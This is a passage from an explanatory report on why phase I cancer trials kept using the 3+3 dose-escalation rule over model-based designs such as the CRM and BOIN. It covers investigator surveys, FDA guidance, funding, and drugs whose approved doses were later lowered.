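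In optional comments, respondents most often described a model-based trial that had turned out slower or larger than a typical 3+3 trial. Others complained about difficulty collecting data in real time, a shortage of experienced statisticians, limited data on doses other than the one the model recommended, and trials that had not selected a safe dose. Overall, 16% reported a poor experience with an alternative design.

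Love and colleagues warn that their convenience sample may not represent the field, and they suspect that people who already knew model-based designs were more likely to reply. The survey results support this. Of 76 respondents, 37 had worked on a trial that used an alternative to a fixed rule, at a time when models guided about 6% of published trials. Twenty-five of 78 respondents were new to dose-finding studies, and if none of them was among the 37, about 70% of the others had worked on such a trial.

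This could bias the result in either direction. People who know the newer designs may need less training than the average investigator, which would make 57% too low. But more than half the replies came from people who had signed up for a workshop, and people sign up for workshops because they want training, which could make the figure too high. The survey also provides little evidence about the black-box objection, because its questions focused on resources, knowledge, training and implementation. The nearest item recorded chief investigators' preference for the 3+3 rule, but not their reasons.

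Earlier surveys found much the same. One questionnaire that Love and colleagues drew on went to every clinical trials unit in the UK (the university and hospital teams that run publicly funded trials). Respondents blamed a lack of expertise and software, and funding and unit structures that did not suit the newer methods. *Cross-sector surveys assessing perceptions of key stakeholders towards barriers, concerns and facilitators* covered the views of trials units, public funders and companies on adaptive designs in the large trials that confirm whether a treatment works. Limited practical knowledge and a preference for traditional designs were among the main barriers there too. Nobody uses the 3+3 rule in such trials, so some of the resistance was probably to any design that changes as results come in.

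A newer survey suggests that unfamiliarity was less of an obstacle for large companies. *Industry Perspectives on Dose Optimization* (Samineni and Gupta, 2023) reports replies from 18 drug companies, collected in 2022, about the obstacles to comparing several doses of a cancer drug. Only four companies (22%) named a lack of familiarity with innovative trial designs. Yet in trials published from 2020 to 2022, industry sponsors used the 3+3 rule about as often as academics did. If the 18 companies were typical, most sponsors knew about the alternatives and used the 3+3 rule anyway. They may not have been typical, since they belonged to a consortium of large firms, and small biotechnology companies may differ. Each company also gave a single reply, from its clinical pharmacologists, and the doctors who run the trials might have answered differently.

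### Whether investigators can overrule a model

Love and colleagues report that, in their experience, clinicians worry they cannot overrule a model's recommendation. Every standard version of the CRM allows them to. In one trial they describe, the statisticians told the steering committee that it could overrule the model and that the final report would record the decisions made. Teams can also design a trial to give clinicians a choice of regimens. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* describes a trial of drug combinations and schedules whose first decision tree gave one recommended regimen for each possible result. The team then extended the tree to show every regimen that met the safety criteria, leaving the clinicians to choose among them.

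Overruling the CRM does little damage to its estimates, because the model records each result against the dose the patient actually took. *Phase I oncology trials incorporating patient choice of dose* tested this in simulated trials where some patients chose the dose one step above the recommended one.

| Share of patients choosing the higher dose | Trials that found the correct MTD | Patients with toxicity | Patients treated below the MTD |
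|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.9% | 21.5% | 32.0% |
| 50% | 44.5% | 27.8% | 21.2% |
| 100% | 42.6% | 34.0% | 10.7% |

The simulated trials found the right dose almost as often when every patient's dose departed from the recommendation as when investigators followed it, but about a third of patients had toxicity instead of about a fifth. The simulations covered only doses above the recommendation, and a cautious investigator would more often want a lower one.

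Investigators overrule the 3+3 rule too. Love and colleagues note that they often take informal account of results at lower doses and of earlier trials, and the 2012 comparison of 84 trials found far more patients treated at doses above the MTD than the textbook rule permits. *Explicit underdose control based on toxicity*, a commentary on dose-finding rules, lists matters that always need a doctor's judgement, such as near-DLTs, harm that appears in later cycles and side effects that may not come from the drug. It adds that ethics boards require statistical rules so that no investigator's judgement can expose patients to unlimited risk. Under either kind of design, then, the rule limits investigators' discretion but doesn't remove it.

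The worry still has some merit. Investigators who understand the 3+3 rule can tell when a case falls outside it. They have the same formal right to overrule a model they cannot follow, but they are less able to tell when they should.

### Whether a model needs knowledge that nobody has yet

Clinicians run a phase I trial because they don't yet know how toxic the drug is, so they find it odd that the CRM requires estimated DLT rates at the start. Love and colleagues say many wrongly believe that this information can come only from the trial itself.

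The example trial shows that a team can set a prior without clinical data. Its doses ran from 0.2 to 120 mg. The clinicians estimated toxicity at particular doses for a best, worst and expected case, and the statisticians turned the estimates into a deliberately weak prior. They also calculated how many patients' worth of evidence the prior represented, to show the clinicians that it would not outweigh the trial's results.

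Before the trial, Love and colleagues worked out what the model would recommend if one patient took 5 mg without toxicity. The dose most likely to have a DLT rate in the target range, 16% to 33%, was 40 mg. But 40 mg also had an estimated 37% chance of being too toxic, so the model recommended 10 mg, where that chance was 21%. Uncertainty about 40 mg led to a lower recommended dose because the wide range of possible toxicity rates included many dangerous ones.

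The earlier worked example shows how much a poor prior matters. Suppose the investigators had been much more pessimistic and given the "more toxic" curve a weight of 50% and the "safer" curve 10%, instead of 25% each. After the same twelve patients, the estimate for dose 3 would have been 28.4% instead of 24.9%, and the trial would still have stayed at that dose. It would have moved down to dose 2 only if they had put more than two-thirds of the weight on the drug being more toxic than they had guessed, and if they believed that, they should have made higher guesses to begin with.

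The objection is stronger early in a trial, when there are few results. But a 3+3 trial also depends on a list of doses guessed before anyone has taken the drug. If the true MTD lies in a wide gap between two of those doses, the trial cannot find it.

### Whether the 3+3 rule is safer

Love and colleagues write that clinicians often say the 3+3 rule gives a safe, conservative estimate of the MTD. The estimate does tend to be low, as the four-dose example showed. But some trials still pass a dose that is too toxic, and the investigators have set no limit on that risk.

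A model-based trial can set one through overdose control, as the example trial did. Love and colleagues also cite work in which model-based designs did better than the 3+3 rule when doctors blamed the drug for side effects it had not caused, a common problem in very ill patients.

On this evidence, the 3+3 rule is safer only in that it more often stops at too low a dose, which protects patients in the phase I trial but may be worse for patients in later trials.

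### Complaints that hold up

Some of the survey respondents' complaints were justified. A 3+3 trial needs the DLT results of the current group before it can continue, while a CRM trial also needs a clean record for every earlier patient, a statistician to run the model, and time for the committee to discuss the output. Respondents said that dependence on real-time data entry had slowed their decisions. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 722 methods papers, still lists this among the obstacles. The problem gets worse as a design uses more kinds of data, because drug levels in the blood, late tumour responses and patients' own reports of side effects are often not ready when the committee has to choose a dose.

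Statisticians' time is also a constraint. *Practical recommendations for implementing a Bayesian adaptive phase I design*, which describes a trial run during the COVID-19 pandemic, acknowledges that the many and sometimes complex choices these designs involve may limit their use. It gives other teams a template showing who must contribute to each choice and when. Computing time matters much less. Simulating 3,000 trials for Love and colleagues' example took four to five hours, using template programs that somebody first had to write.

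The complaint about size is harder to judge. The CRM used three to four fewer patients than the 3+3 rule in one comparison that Love and colleagues cite, and the real model-based trials that van Brummelen and colleagues reviewed were smaller and shorter. But the 3+3 rule treats only 13 patients on average in the four-dose example, about half as many as a CRM trial planned for 25 or 30. Love and colleagues accept that model-based trials need not be smaller and say the savings come later, through fewer dose corrections and fewer failures in expensive trials. That may be right, but the investigator who recruits the extra patients is often not the one who benefits.

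The complaint about thin data on other doses is also fair, since the CRM treats few patients away from the target dose, which makes it harder to study how the drug's effects change with dose.

### How familiarity reproduces itself

Most trials use the 3+3 rule, so most oncologists learn it by working on them. Journals also contain many examples to follow, whereas Love and colleagues could point to few practical accounts of model-based trials. Someone who takes a course in the CRM may then find no trial to use it on.

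A 3+3 protocol is also easier to write. Apart from the list of doses, its escalation rules barely change from drug to drug, so a team with a grant deadline can reuse the wording from its last trial. A CRM protocol needs new starting guesses and new simulations each time. Love and colleagues are not surprised that clinicians short of time prefer simple, familiar methods.

A unit's first model-based phase I trial is the hardest. *Challenges in implementing model-based phase I designs* (Frangou, Holmes and colleagues, 2017) describes a UK trials unit running its first. The statistician, the chief investigator and the trial manager all had to learn new skills, and the trial needed a different approach to funding and data collection. A second trial should be easier, but only units that run a first one get that benefit.

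Statisticians may have made this worse by inventing so many alternatives. Riviere and colleagues found 491 papers since 1990 that proposed a new dose-finding design or extended an old one, more than 60% of them model-based. An investigator who decided to leave the 3+3 rule still had to choose among these designs, and respondents to the 2015 survey asked for agreement on which model to use. Investigators gained experience with the same rule in every 3+3 trial, while the few model-based trials were spread over many designs. Many of the designs also lacked usable software. About half of the recent papers that Riviere and colleagues checked offered code, an app or a promise to share one, up from about 30% in 2010.

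Other kinds of early trial show the same inertia. In *Adaptive designs at CTUs*, a set of slides on UK trials units, Jaki gives his impression that many early-phase trials rest on methods from 1960, 1973 and 1989. The 1973 method is the 3+3 rule, and the other two, by Gehan and Simon, are for deciding whether a drug is active enough to justify further study. Yet he thought the UK public sector had been good at adopting new statistical methods for phase III trials, so British researchers were not simply hostile to new statistics.

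A few companies broke the cycle by supplying the missing experience. According to Love and colleagues, AstraZeneca had used model-based designs for all its early dose-escalation trials in oncology since 2014. It ran an education programme, gave staff standard simulation software, and prepared every possible scenario before each dose meeting. Roche's early development group wrote its own software and held joint forums for statisticians and doctors. Boehringer Ingelheim trained statisticians and doctors and gave them template text, so that its teams could copy a model-based protocol as easily as others copied a 3+3 one. Employees of all three companies were among the paper's authors and supplied this information. The companies acted because inaccurate doses from 3+3 trials had led to failures in phase II and III trials, which the companies paid for.

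## Protocol review, funding and the cost of setting up a model

AstraZeneca, Roche and Boehringer Ingelheim could spread the cost of training and software over many trials. Most investigators plan one trial at a time and need approval from a funder, an ethics committee and a regulator before any patient enrols. A model-based design adds work at each stage, much of it before anyone has agreed to pay for it.

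### From the idea to the first patient

Under any design, the team first chooses the patients, the starting dose, the steps between doses and the definition of a DLT. A 3+3 team then has little left to do, because the escalation rules fit in a paragraph.

A CRM team has to choose the target DLT rate, the starting guesses, the formula for the curve, the prior, the number of patients and the rules for stopping early. Nobody can tell just by looking whether these choices will work well together, so a statistician has to simulate trials that use them. For a trial with four doses, the statistician might invent six versions of the drug: four that each have a different right dose, one that is too toxic at every dose, and one that is safe at every dose.

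The team needs many simulated trials to compare versions of the design. If a design picks the right dose half the time, an estimate from 1,000 simulated trials will usually be within about three percentage points of that figure. To tell apart two versions that differ by two points, the team needs closer to 10,000 simulated trials of each.

An ethics committee might well object that the CRM can repeat a dose after two DLTs in three patients, as it did in the worked example, and ask for a rule against this. Suppose the true DLT rate at dose 3 is 25%, which makes it the right dose. Two or more of the first three patients at that dose will have a DLT in about 16% of trials, and the new rule would send all of those trials down to dose 2. At dose 4, where the true rate is 40%, the rule would move down 35% of the trials that got there. Whether the rule is worth adding depends on how many trials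 reach dose 4 and whether a trial can return to dose 3, so the statistician has to rerun the simulations and rewrite the results.

| Stage | 3+3 rule | CRM | BOIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices beyond the doses and DLT definition | Almost none | Target, starting guesses, curve, prior, number of patients, stopping rules | Target, two reference rates, number of patients, stopping rules |
| Simulation | Optional | Needed to check the choices | Needed to choose the number of patients, but a web application runs it |
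| Escalation rules in the protocol | Standard paragraph | New text and a simulation report | Decision table and simulation results |
| After each group | Count the DLTs | Check all patients' data, refit the model, discuss the result | Count the DLTs and read the table |

### What reviewers ask to see

In January 2026 the FDA published a draft of *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), its advice on methods that combine a prior with a trial's results, as the CRM does. The draft is mainly about trials meant to show that a drug works, and dose-finding in cancer gets a single paragraph. Still, it shows what FDA statisticians look for when a company brings them a prior. They want:

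- a full description of the prior, the reasons its assumptions are plausible, and any data behind it;
- estimates of how the design will perform, in enough detail for the FDA to check them;
- a report on any simulations, including the code;
- an account of how the team will deal with failures in the computation.

For complex designs, the FDA also wants a comparison with simpler ones and recommends a meeting before the trial starts. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a paper for trial teams, summarizes the draft as three expectations and includes a checklist for planning documents and submissions.

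Some of these requests protect patients. *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* (Viele, 2026) describes a prior that seems to express no opinion about a response rate. If the first five patients all respond, it gives a 99.95% probability that more than 99.9% of all patients would. With the same prior in a phase I trial, three patients without a DLT would count as near proof that the dose never causes one. Statisticians with experience know to avoid this prior, but a reviewer cannot assume that every team has an experienced statistician.

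Many Bayesian analyses estimate their answers by random sampling, which can go wrong without any obvious sign, so the FDA asks for the settings, diagnostics and random seeds. These checks matter less for the simplest models, such as a CRM with one parameter, because a computer can calculate their results directly. Models with more parameters usually need sampling.

The list is not binding. The FDA states that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that sponsors may use another approach that complies with the law. But the list was written with large trials in mind, and a small team planning a phase I study may find it hard to tell how much of it applies.

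Ethics committees have had even less guidance. Their members judge a trial from its protocol, and *SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions for early phase dose-finding clinical trials* notes that protocols vary greatly in content and quality. SPIRIT, a general checklist for trial protocols, dates from 2013, and its extension to dose-finding trials came later. Before the extension, a committee member reading a CRM protocol for the first time had no checklist for dose-finding trials to help judge whether anything was missing.

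### What regulators said, and what trial teams could see

Regulators did not require the 3+3 rule, and European guidance from 2006 and FDA guidance from 2011 recommended considering alternatives. Skånland and Tjønnfjord cite the FDA's view that model-based designs are more likely to find the correct MTD and to give patients appropriate doses. In November 2019 the FDA issued its final guidance on adaptive trials, which change course according to preset rules. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *Adaptive Clinical Trials* that the final version added detail on Bayesian designs and accepted that a monitoring committee's recommendations may depart from the planned algorithm. That should have reassured clinicians who feared they could not overrule a model, though the guidance covers all kinds of adaptive trials.

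The 2026 draft goes further and names particular designs for cancer dose-finding, including the CRM, BOIN and mTPI. According to the draft, supporters hope these designs will reach the MTD sooner, give less toxicity or more benefit at the chosen dose, and allow more freedom over group sizes and the timing of assessments. The FDA does not rank these designs or tell sponsors to stop using the 3+3 rule.

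There is less direct evidence about what investigators thought regulators wanted. Viele works for Berry Consultants, a firm that designs Bayesian trials and so gains from their spread. He reports that people involved in trials have often told the firm not to use Bayesian methods without an informative prior, one that brings in outside evidence. He asks the FDA to say plainly that such methods are also acceptable in simple trials. He also worries that two companies might face different demands from different reviewers, and that a new reviewer might reopen a prior the previous one had accepted, which cannot happen in a 3+3 trial because it has no prior.

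The FDA's approvals also gave companies little reason to drop the 3+3 rule. Skånland and Tjønnfjord list nine phase I trials of eight targeted drugs for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, all of which used the rule. By the time of their review in 2022, the FDA had approved seven of the eight drugs for at least one cancer, although the maker of one had since withdrawn it. These approvals show that using the rule seldom kept a drug off the market, but not that the FDA liked it, because approval depends mostly on later trials. A company could reasonably conclude that it risked nothing by ignoring the agency's advice to consider alternatives.

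Using an alternative to the 3+3 rule, however, meant extra discussion. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which held a workshop with the FDA on choosing cancer doses in February 2024, says in *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology* that investigators should discuss newer designs with the FDA and that several kinds of meeting exist for this. In *Optimizing Dosing in Oncology Drug Development* (2021), the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research recommended starting these talks before the company applies for permission to test the drug in people. Early advice can prevent a costly mistake, but someone has to prepare the documents, and a company eager to start its trial may prefer a design that raises fewer questions.

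The FDA's limited capacity to review complex trial designs was part of the problem. Drug companies pay fees that help fund its reviews, and their latest agreement with the agency set goals for improving that capacity. The FDA published the Bayesian draft partly to meet a commitment in the agreement. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) describes a US government pilot programme, proposed in June 2026, to cut the start-up time of first-in-human trials. Faster review would help every design, and would help model-based trials more than most if their statistics were causing the delay.

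### The FDA's determination on BOIN

BOIN's inventors instead asked the FDA to assess the method apart from any one trial. The FDA has a programme for drug development tools that keep changing and so cannot go through formal qualification. If it accepts a tool after a thorough review, it calls the tool "fit-for-purpose" and publishes the decision to encourage wider use. FDA's *Drug Development Tools* lists four such decisions, with BOIN's dated 10 December 2021.

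Ying Yuan and J. Jack Lee, of the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, applied to the FDA in March 2020. According to Gao, Fernandes and Klein's *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, the FDA reviewers found technical problems in the derivation of the design published in a statistics journal in 2015. The reviewers sent three sets of questions and received a revised version each time. The applicants replied in 5, 16 and 10 days, about a month in all, but the decision came 21 months after the application. A team planning a single trial could not wait that long to have its method approved.

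The derivation concerns the cut-offs in BOIN's decision table, which are meant to minimize the chance of a wrong decision when the true DLT rate is either the target or one of the two reference rates. If the earlier example's rates of 30%, 18% and 42% are equally likely, the smallest possible chance is calculated as follows.

| Patients at the dose | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|
| 3 | 54% |
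| 6 | 49% |
| 12 | 43% |

Choosing at random would be wrong 67% of the time. After three patients, the best possible rule is only modestly better, because three patients provide so little information. But a trial involves many such decisions, and later ones can correct an early mistake.

The reviewers mostly corrected the handling of borderline cases. In the 2015 version, for instance, the dose went down if the share of patients with a DLT equalled or exceeded the upper cut-off, whereas in the revised version it goes down only if the share exceeds it. At a target of 30%, with the usual reference rates, the share can never exactly equal the cut-off, so this change affects no decision. The applicants also told the FDA that the revised formulas gave the cut-offs already used in their software, so the review corrected the mathematics without changing the table that doctors use.

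The decision covers only the version of BOIN that gives the three possible rates equal weight, which produces one pair of cut-offs for every dose and every number of patients. With unequal weights, the formula for going up can give a higher cut-off than the formula for going down, and a computer then has to search for a usable pair. The FDA warns in its *Determination Letter* that BOIN may misjudge the relation between dose and toxicity when patients take a combination of drugs, because a higher dose level may not be more toxic, or when side effects appear late. The agency also noted that BOIN performed well in the simulations it saw, but that such results depend on the scenarios chosen and that other designs may have performed well too.

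After the decision, a sponsor using BOIN no longer has to defend its derivation from scratch, but must still submit a protocol, choose a target toxicity rate and show that the design suits the drug. The FDA also said that sponsors remain free to use other methods. Companies use both the CRM and the 3+3 rule, though neither is on the list. The 3+3 rule had been customary for decades before the programme issued its first decision in 2013, so nobody ever had to submit a derivation for it.

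### Who pays for the design work

Love and colleagues conclude that many leading drug companies use model-based designs routinely, while universities use them less. A large company already employs statisticians, who can spend weeks on simulations before anyone approves the trial. At a university, the money for a statistician's time often comes from the grant the team is still applying for, and if the application fails, nobody pays for the work. This is why so many of the survey's respondents complained about the lack of resources for designing trials before they are funded.

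The company also collects the savings. Suppose the extra design work costs $100,000 and a failed late-stage trial costs $50 million. The work pays for itself if it prevents one failure in every 500 drug programmes. A university team pays the same for the design work, but if its phase I trial picks the wrong dose, whoever funds the later trials usually takes the loss.

This explains the behaviour of a few large companies better than that of industry as a whole, since industry sponsors used the 3+3 rule about as often as academics did. Small companies may account for some of the difference, because a firm that hopes to sell its drug after phase I gains little from a better phase III result and may care more about starting quickly.

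Public funders did not oppose the newer designs. Cornelius and Bond report that one of the working groups formed after a 2014 meeting of the UK's National Institute for Health Research, which funds trials, set out to write practical guidelines on the tools, choices and assumptions involved in running such a study. Guidelines like these make a team's first trial easier, but the team still needs money to pay a statistician before the grant arrives. Love and colleagues call for support from funders, regulators and journal editors together. Funders are best placed to solve the money problem, for example by paying for design work separately.

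Software has reduced the setup work most for BOIN. Its inventors offer a web application, *Bayesian Optimal Interval (BOIN) Design for Phase I Clinical Trials*, that they were still updating in June 2026. The user enters the number of doses and patients, the target and a set of assumed toxicity rates, and the application runs the simulations. A safety rule removes a dose if the probability that its DLT rate exceeds the target passes a chosen limit. With a target of 30%, a limit of 95% and no prior opinion about the rate, BOIN removes a dose after three DLTs in three patients or four in six. After two in three or three in six, it lowers the dose without removing the current one. A team can look up these numbers, put them in the protocol and show them to an ethics committee without writing any code.

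The AACR also says that apps and software packages have made newer designs easier to understand and use, but that investigators still seldom choose them, because they are complex. Skånland and Tjønnfjord think clinicians are more likely to accept an improved 3+3 rule than a design that demands statistical expertise. They list three possible improvements: adjusting the size of dose steps to the toxicity seen so far, treating more patients, and counting DLTs beyond the first cycle. Counting later DLTs would address a weakness that most CRM trials share with the 3+3 rule. But investigators who treated more than six patients at a dose would need a table like BOIN's.

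## Why errors in dose choice went unnoticed until late

A model-based design took a team extra work before the trial began, while the consequences of a wrong dose appeared years later. Few phase I investigators would ever learn that their dose had been wrong.

### What a phase I team could see

Investigators finish a phase I trial when they name a dose. By then they know how many patients had a dose-limiting toxicity in the first cycle or two, and colleagues and ethics committees can judge them on that record. The investigators don't know whether patients could stay on the dose for a year, or whether a lower one would work as well.

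Watching patients for a cycle or two suited chemotherapy better than the drugs that followed it, because patients take many of the newer drugs for much longer. *Current issues in dose-finding designs* (Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues, 2024) reports that lung cancer patients on a single immunotherapy drug stay on treatment about twice as long as those on a pair of chemotherapy drugs. Suppose 5% of patients have a severe side effect in each month of treatment. The DLT rate in the first cycle is then 5%, and the 3+3 rule will escalate past that dose 97% of the time. But 19% of patients will have had a severe side effect after four months, and 46% after a year.

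Some side effects also start late. Skånland and Tjønnfjord describe a trial of the lymphoma drug zandelisib in which the most common side effects appeared after the second cycle. Other side effects are too mild to count as DLTs. At a meeting reported in AACR's *What Is a 'Tolerable' Dose?* (2025), the oncologist Mark Kris pointed out that grade 2, which many researchers call tolerable, includes vomiting and six extra bowel movements a day. A patient might put up with that for a week but not for two years.

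### Why later trials did not expose a wrong dose

A phase III trial usually compares one dose of a new drug with a placebo or an older treatment. If the drug does better, the trial shows that this dose is better than the alternative, but not whether a lower dose would have worked as well. *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* cites a study of cancer drugs that the FDA first approved between 2010 and August 2021. For about 80% of them, companies did no further work on the dose after the phase I escalation.

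The ovarian cancer drug niraparib shows how a good result can hide a poor dose. A phase I trial based on the 3+3 rule put the MTD at 300 mg a day, and the company used that dose in phase III. Among patients with an inherited BRCA mutation, the median time before the cancer progressed was 21.0 months on niraparib and 5.5 months on placebo. But 253 of the 367 patients who took the drug (69%) had to cut their dose to 200 mg, and 128 of those later went down to 100 mg. The FDA's reviewers knew this and still accepted 300 mg in 2017, because the drug worked so well and the label told doctors when to reduce the dose.

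In 2020 the label changed to recommend 200 mg for patients who weigh less than 77 kg or have a low platelet count. The company had found that patients on reduced doses went as long without progression as those who stayed on 300 mg. That comparison is weak evidence, because patients were not randomly assigned to these doses, and they had to stay on treatment long enough to have a reduction.

When a late trial fails, the dose is only one of several possible causes. In February 2021, the FDA gave early approval to melphalan flufenamide, for multiple myeloma, at 40 mg, the MTD from a 3+3 trial. In the next trial, patients on that dose lived a median of 19.7 months, compared with 25.0 months for patients on an older drug, though the margin of error included no difference in survival. The FDA withdrew the approval in 2024, and one of its objections was the lack of an appropriate dose. The trial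 tested no other dose, so nobody knows whether the drug would have kept its approval at a lower one.

Most cancer drugs fail anyway, so failures caused by the dose are hard to pick out. The same review puts the chance of approval for cancer drugs in development from 2011 to 2020 at 5.3%. If a better phase I design raised it to 6.3%, researchers would need about 8,600 drug programmes under each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Even if the better design doubled the success rate, they would need about 400 under each, and the large review of trials from 2008 to 2014 found only 92 that were model-based. No investigator could notice such a difference from experience. The few companies that blamed the 3+3 rule for late failures, such as AstraZeneca and Roche, had many programmes to look back on.

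### Where more drug stopped helping

As early as 1994, an international guideline for drug companies warned that the highest tolerated dose would not always be the best one, and that toxicity could make patients stop taking a drug that might have helped them.

A targeted drug works by blocking a particular protein. Once the drug has blocked nearly all of that protein, a higher dose can add little benefit, but it can still act on other proteins and cause side effects.

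Ibrutinib, a leukaemia drug that blocks an enzyme called BTK, is the clearest case in Skånland and Tjønnfjord's review. The first trial tested five daily doses from 1.25 to 12.5 mg per kilogram. The drug filled over 95% of its target at every dose from 2.5 mg per kilogram up, and response rates were similar across those doses. Only two of 56 patients had a DLT, so the trial never reached an MTD in the usual sense. In that case, the protocol called for a dose three levels above the lowest one that filled the target. This was the highest dose tested, 12.5 mg per kilogram, or 875 mg a day for a 70 kg patient.

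A second trial of ibrutinib found the same response rate at 420 mg and 840 mg, and the FDA approved 420 mg in 2014. That was still about 2.4 times the dose that had filled the drug's target in the first trial. In a later pilot study, patients stepped down from 420 to 280 and then to 140 mg, and the drug continued to block its target. But blocking the target doesn't guarantee control of the cancer, and only a randomized comparison could show that 140 mg works as well as 420 mg. In one study of patients outside trials, 41% had stopped ibrutinib because they could not tolerate it.

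Skånland and Tjønnfjord also cite an analysis of 683 patients in 24 phase I trials, in which patients on low doses of targeted drugs did no worse than the others. But few patients in phase I trials respond to any dose, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

A better escalation design helps less when benefit levels off as the dose rises. The drug discussed earlier has four doses, with DLT rates of 5%, 12%, 25% and 40%. If those doses shrink tumours in 20%, 38%, 40% and 40% of patients, moving from dose 2 to dose 3 helps two more patients in every hundred and gives 13 more a DLT, so most doctors would choose dose 2. A CRM with a 25% target is designed to find dose 3, so the better it works, the more often it picks the wrong dose for this drug. The 3+3 rule picks dose 2 about a third of the time, but by accident. Thall and colleagues object to both methods for the same reason.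 They note that a CRM with a 30% target would choose a dose with a 40% DLT rate over one with a 1% rate, which makes sense only if more drug always does more good.

This weakened the case for switching. Statisticians could show that the CRM found the MTD more often, but an investigator testing a targeted drug could fairly question whether finding the MTD was useful. More than half of the cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2021 had no MTD.

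Investigators can recommend a dose below the MTD after a 3+3 trial. Duvelisib, another leukaemia drug, had an MTD of 75 mg twice a day, but its effect on the target was greatest at 25 mg. The investigators treated 179 more patients at one dose or the other, found similar response rates, and recommended 25 mg. Even so, the drug's label carries a warning about severe toxicity.

### Doses that changed after approval

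The FDA sometimes approved a drug and then required the company to study the dose further. *US FDA's Dose Optimization Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments of Oncology Approvals* (Gendy, Nomura and colleagues, 2024) describes two drugs whose labels changed as a result. Cabazitaxel, a chemotherapy drug, came to market in 2010 at 25 mg per square metre of body surface. Because of infections and damage to blood cells, the FDA required two studies of a lower dose, and seven years later it cut the recommended dose to 20 mg per square metre. The dose of ceritinib, a lung cancer drug, went from 750 mg on an empty stomach to 450 mg with food.

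| Drug | Dose on the first label | Later label | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capecitabine | 1,250 mg/m² twice a day (1998) | 1,000 mg/m² added as a starting dose for metastatic breast cancer (2022) | 24 |
| Cabazitaxel | 25 mg/m² (2010) | 20 mg/m² (2017) | 7 |
| Ceritinib | 750 mg without food (2014) | 450 mg with food (2017) | nearly 4 |
| Niraparib | 300 mg (2017) | 200 mg for lighter patients or those with few platelets (2020) | 3 |

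The cut in ceritinib's dose from 750 mg without food to 450 mg with food may be smaller than it looks, because patients absorb more of some similar drugs with food. For example, a high-fat meal doubles the blood level of pazopanib, a kidney cancer drug. Patients taking 450 mg of ceritinib with a meal may therefore absorb nearly as much as those taking 750 mg without one. The dosing problem affected the chemotherapy drugs capecitabine and cabazitaxel as well as targeted drugs, even though more chemotherapy was supposed to work better.

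Gendy and colleagues, who work for the drug company Merck, also counted how often the FDA asked for such studies, either as postmarketing requirements, which it imposes, or as commitments, which companies agree to. Of 42 new cancer drugs approved from 2010 to 2015, the FDA asked for dose studies of 14, and for ten of those the company had proposed the MTD as the labelled dose. From 2016 to 2022, it asked for dose studies of 15 of 94. Friends of Cancer Research counted many more, 78 of 132 new drugs from 2012 to 2022. Gendy and colleagues left out studies of patients with liver or kidney disease and studies of drug interactions, and the higher count may include them.

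An FDA analysis of new cancer drugs approved from 2010 to 2022 found that companies took a median of six years to complete a required dose study. Eleven completed requirements led to only five dosage changes. Where the dosage did not change, the approved dose may have been right, or the study may have been too small to show that it was wrong. *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* suggests that a company could conclude from these numbers that putting off dose work until after approval was worth the risk.

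### What doctors did in the meantime

Oncologists noticed the problem long before most labels changed. In one survey of 119 oncologists, 87% had started patients below the recommended dose, and 85% did not believe the recommended dose was necessarily more effective than a lower one. Thall and colleagues cite another survey, published in 2022, in which 41% of oncologists who treated breast or digestive cancers with capecitabine regularly started patients below the labelled dose.

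The same trouble had appeared in the phase III trials. *Project Optimus, an FDA initiative* cites a review in which 48% of patients who took targeted drugs at the dose chosen in phase I needed a change of dose or schedule. *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* gives a similar figure for oral drugs that the FDA approved from 2002 to 2015: 45% of phase III patients had to reduce the dose. The rate of changes was 38% when the approved dose was below the MTD and 50% when it was not, so aiming at the MTD was only part of the problem.

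A doctor who lowered a dose had solved her patient's problem and had no reason to report the change to the people who had run the phase I trial years earlier. Some reductions never reached the prescription records. KFF Health News' *How Much of a Cancer Drug Is Too Much?* describes how Kathy Miller, an oncologist in Indiana, gives breast cancer patients 400 mg of ribociclib (sold as Kisqali) instead of the labelled 600. Insurers kept challenging the lower prescription, so she writes 600 mg and tells patients to take two of the three pills. A researcher who looked at those prescriptions would conclude that her patients tolerate the full dose.

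Trials of new combinations could also repeat an old dosing error. Speakers at the AACR meeting said that when a company adds its new drug to an approved chemotherapy, the FDA may require the approved chemotherapy dose, even if most doctors no longer use that dose.

### Who earns more from a higher dose

A company that sells a drug by the milligram loses revenue if patients need less of it. KFF Health News reports that Merck sold nearly $32 billion of the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab (Keytruda) last year, almost half of the company's drug sales. KFF also cites an estimate that the US health system could have saved about $31 billion in 2024 if patients had received the minimum necessary doses of 29 expensive cancer drugs.

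The estimate comes from a preliminary University of Chicago study presented at a cancer conference in 2026. According to *Lowering doses of cancer drugs could slash global health spending*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the researchers judged that 21 of the 29 drugs might work as well at lower or less frequent doses. They relied mostly on public data about how the drugs behave in the body, such as how long antibodies stay in the blood, and did not compare patients on different doses. ICIJ reports the saving as up to $31.1 billion worldwide, not in the United States alone. This is probably correct, since ICIJ interviewed two of the researchers and gives worldwide figures for particular drugs, including more than $14 billion for pembrolizumab. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that has also funded ICIJ, paid for the study.

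The $31 billion is best read as an upper limit. It holds only if lower doses work as well, which randomized trials have tested for only a few of the drugs, and if companies don't raise their prices to make up the loss. Lower doses also don't always cost less today. *The impact of pricing strategy on the costs of oral anti‐cancer drugs* covers 41 uses of cancer pills, and in 13 of them the company charged the same price for a weak pill as for a strong one.

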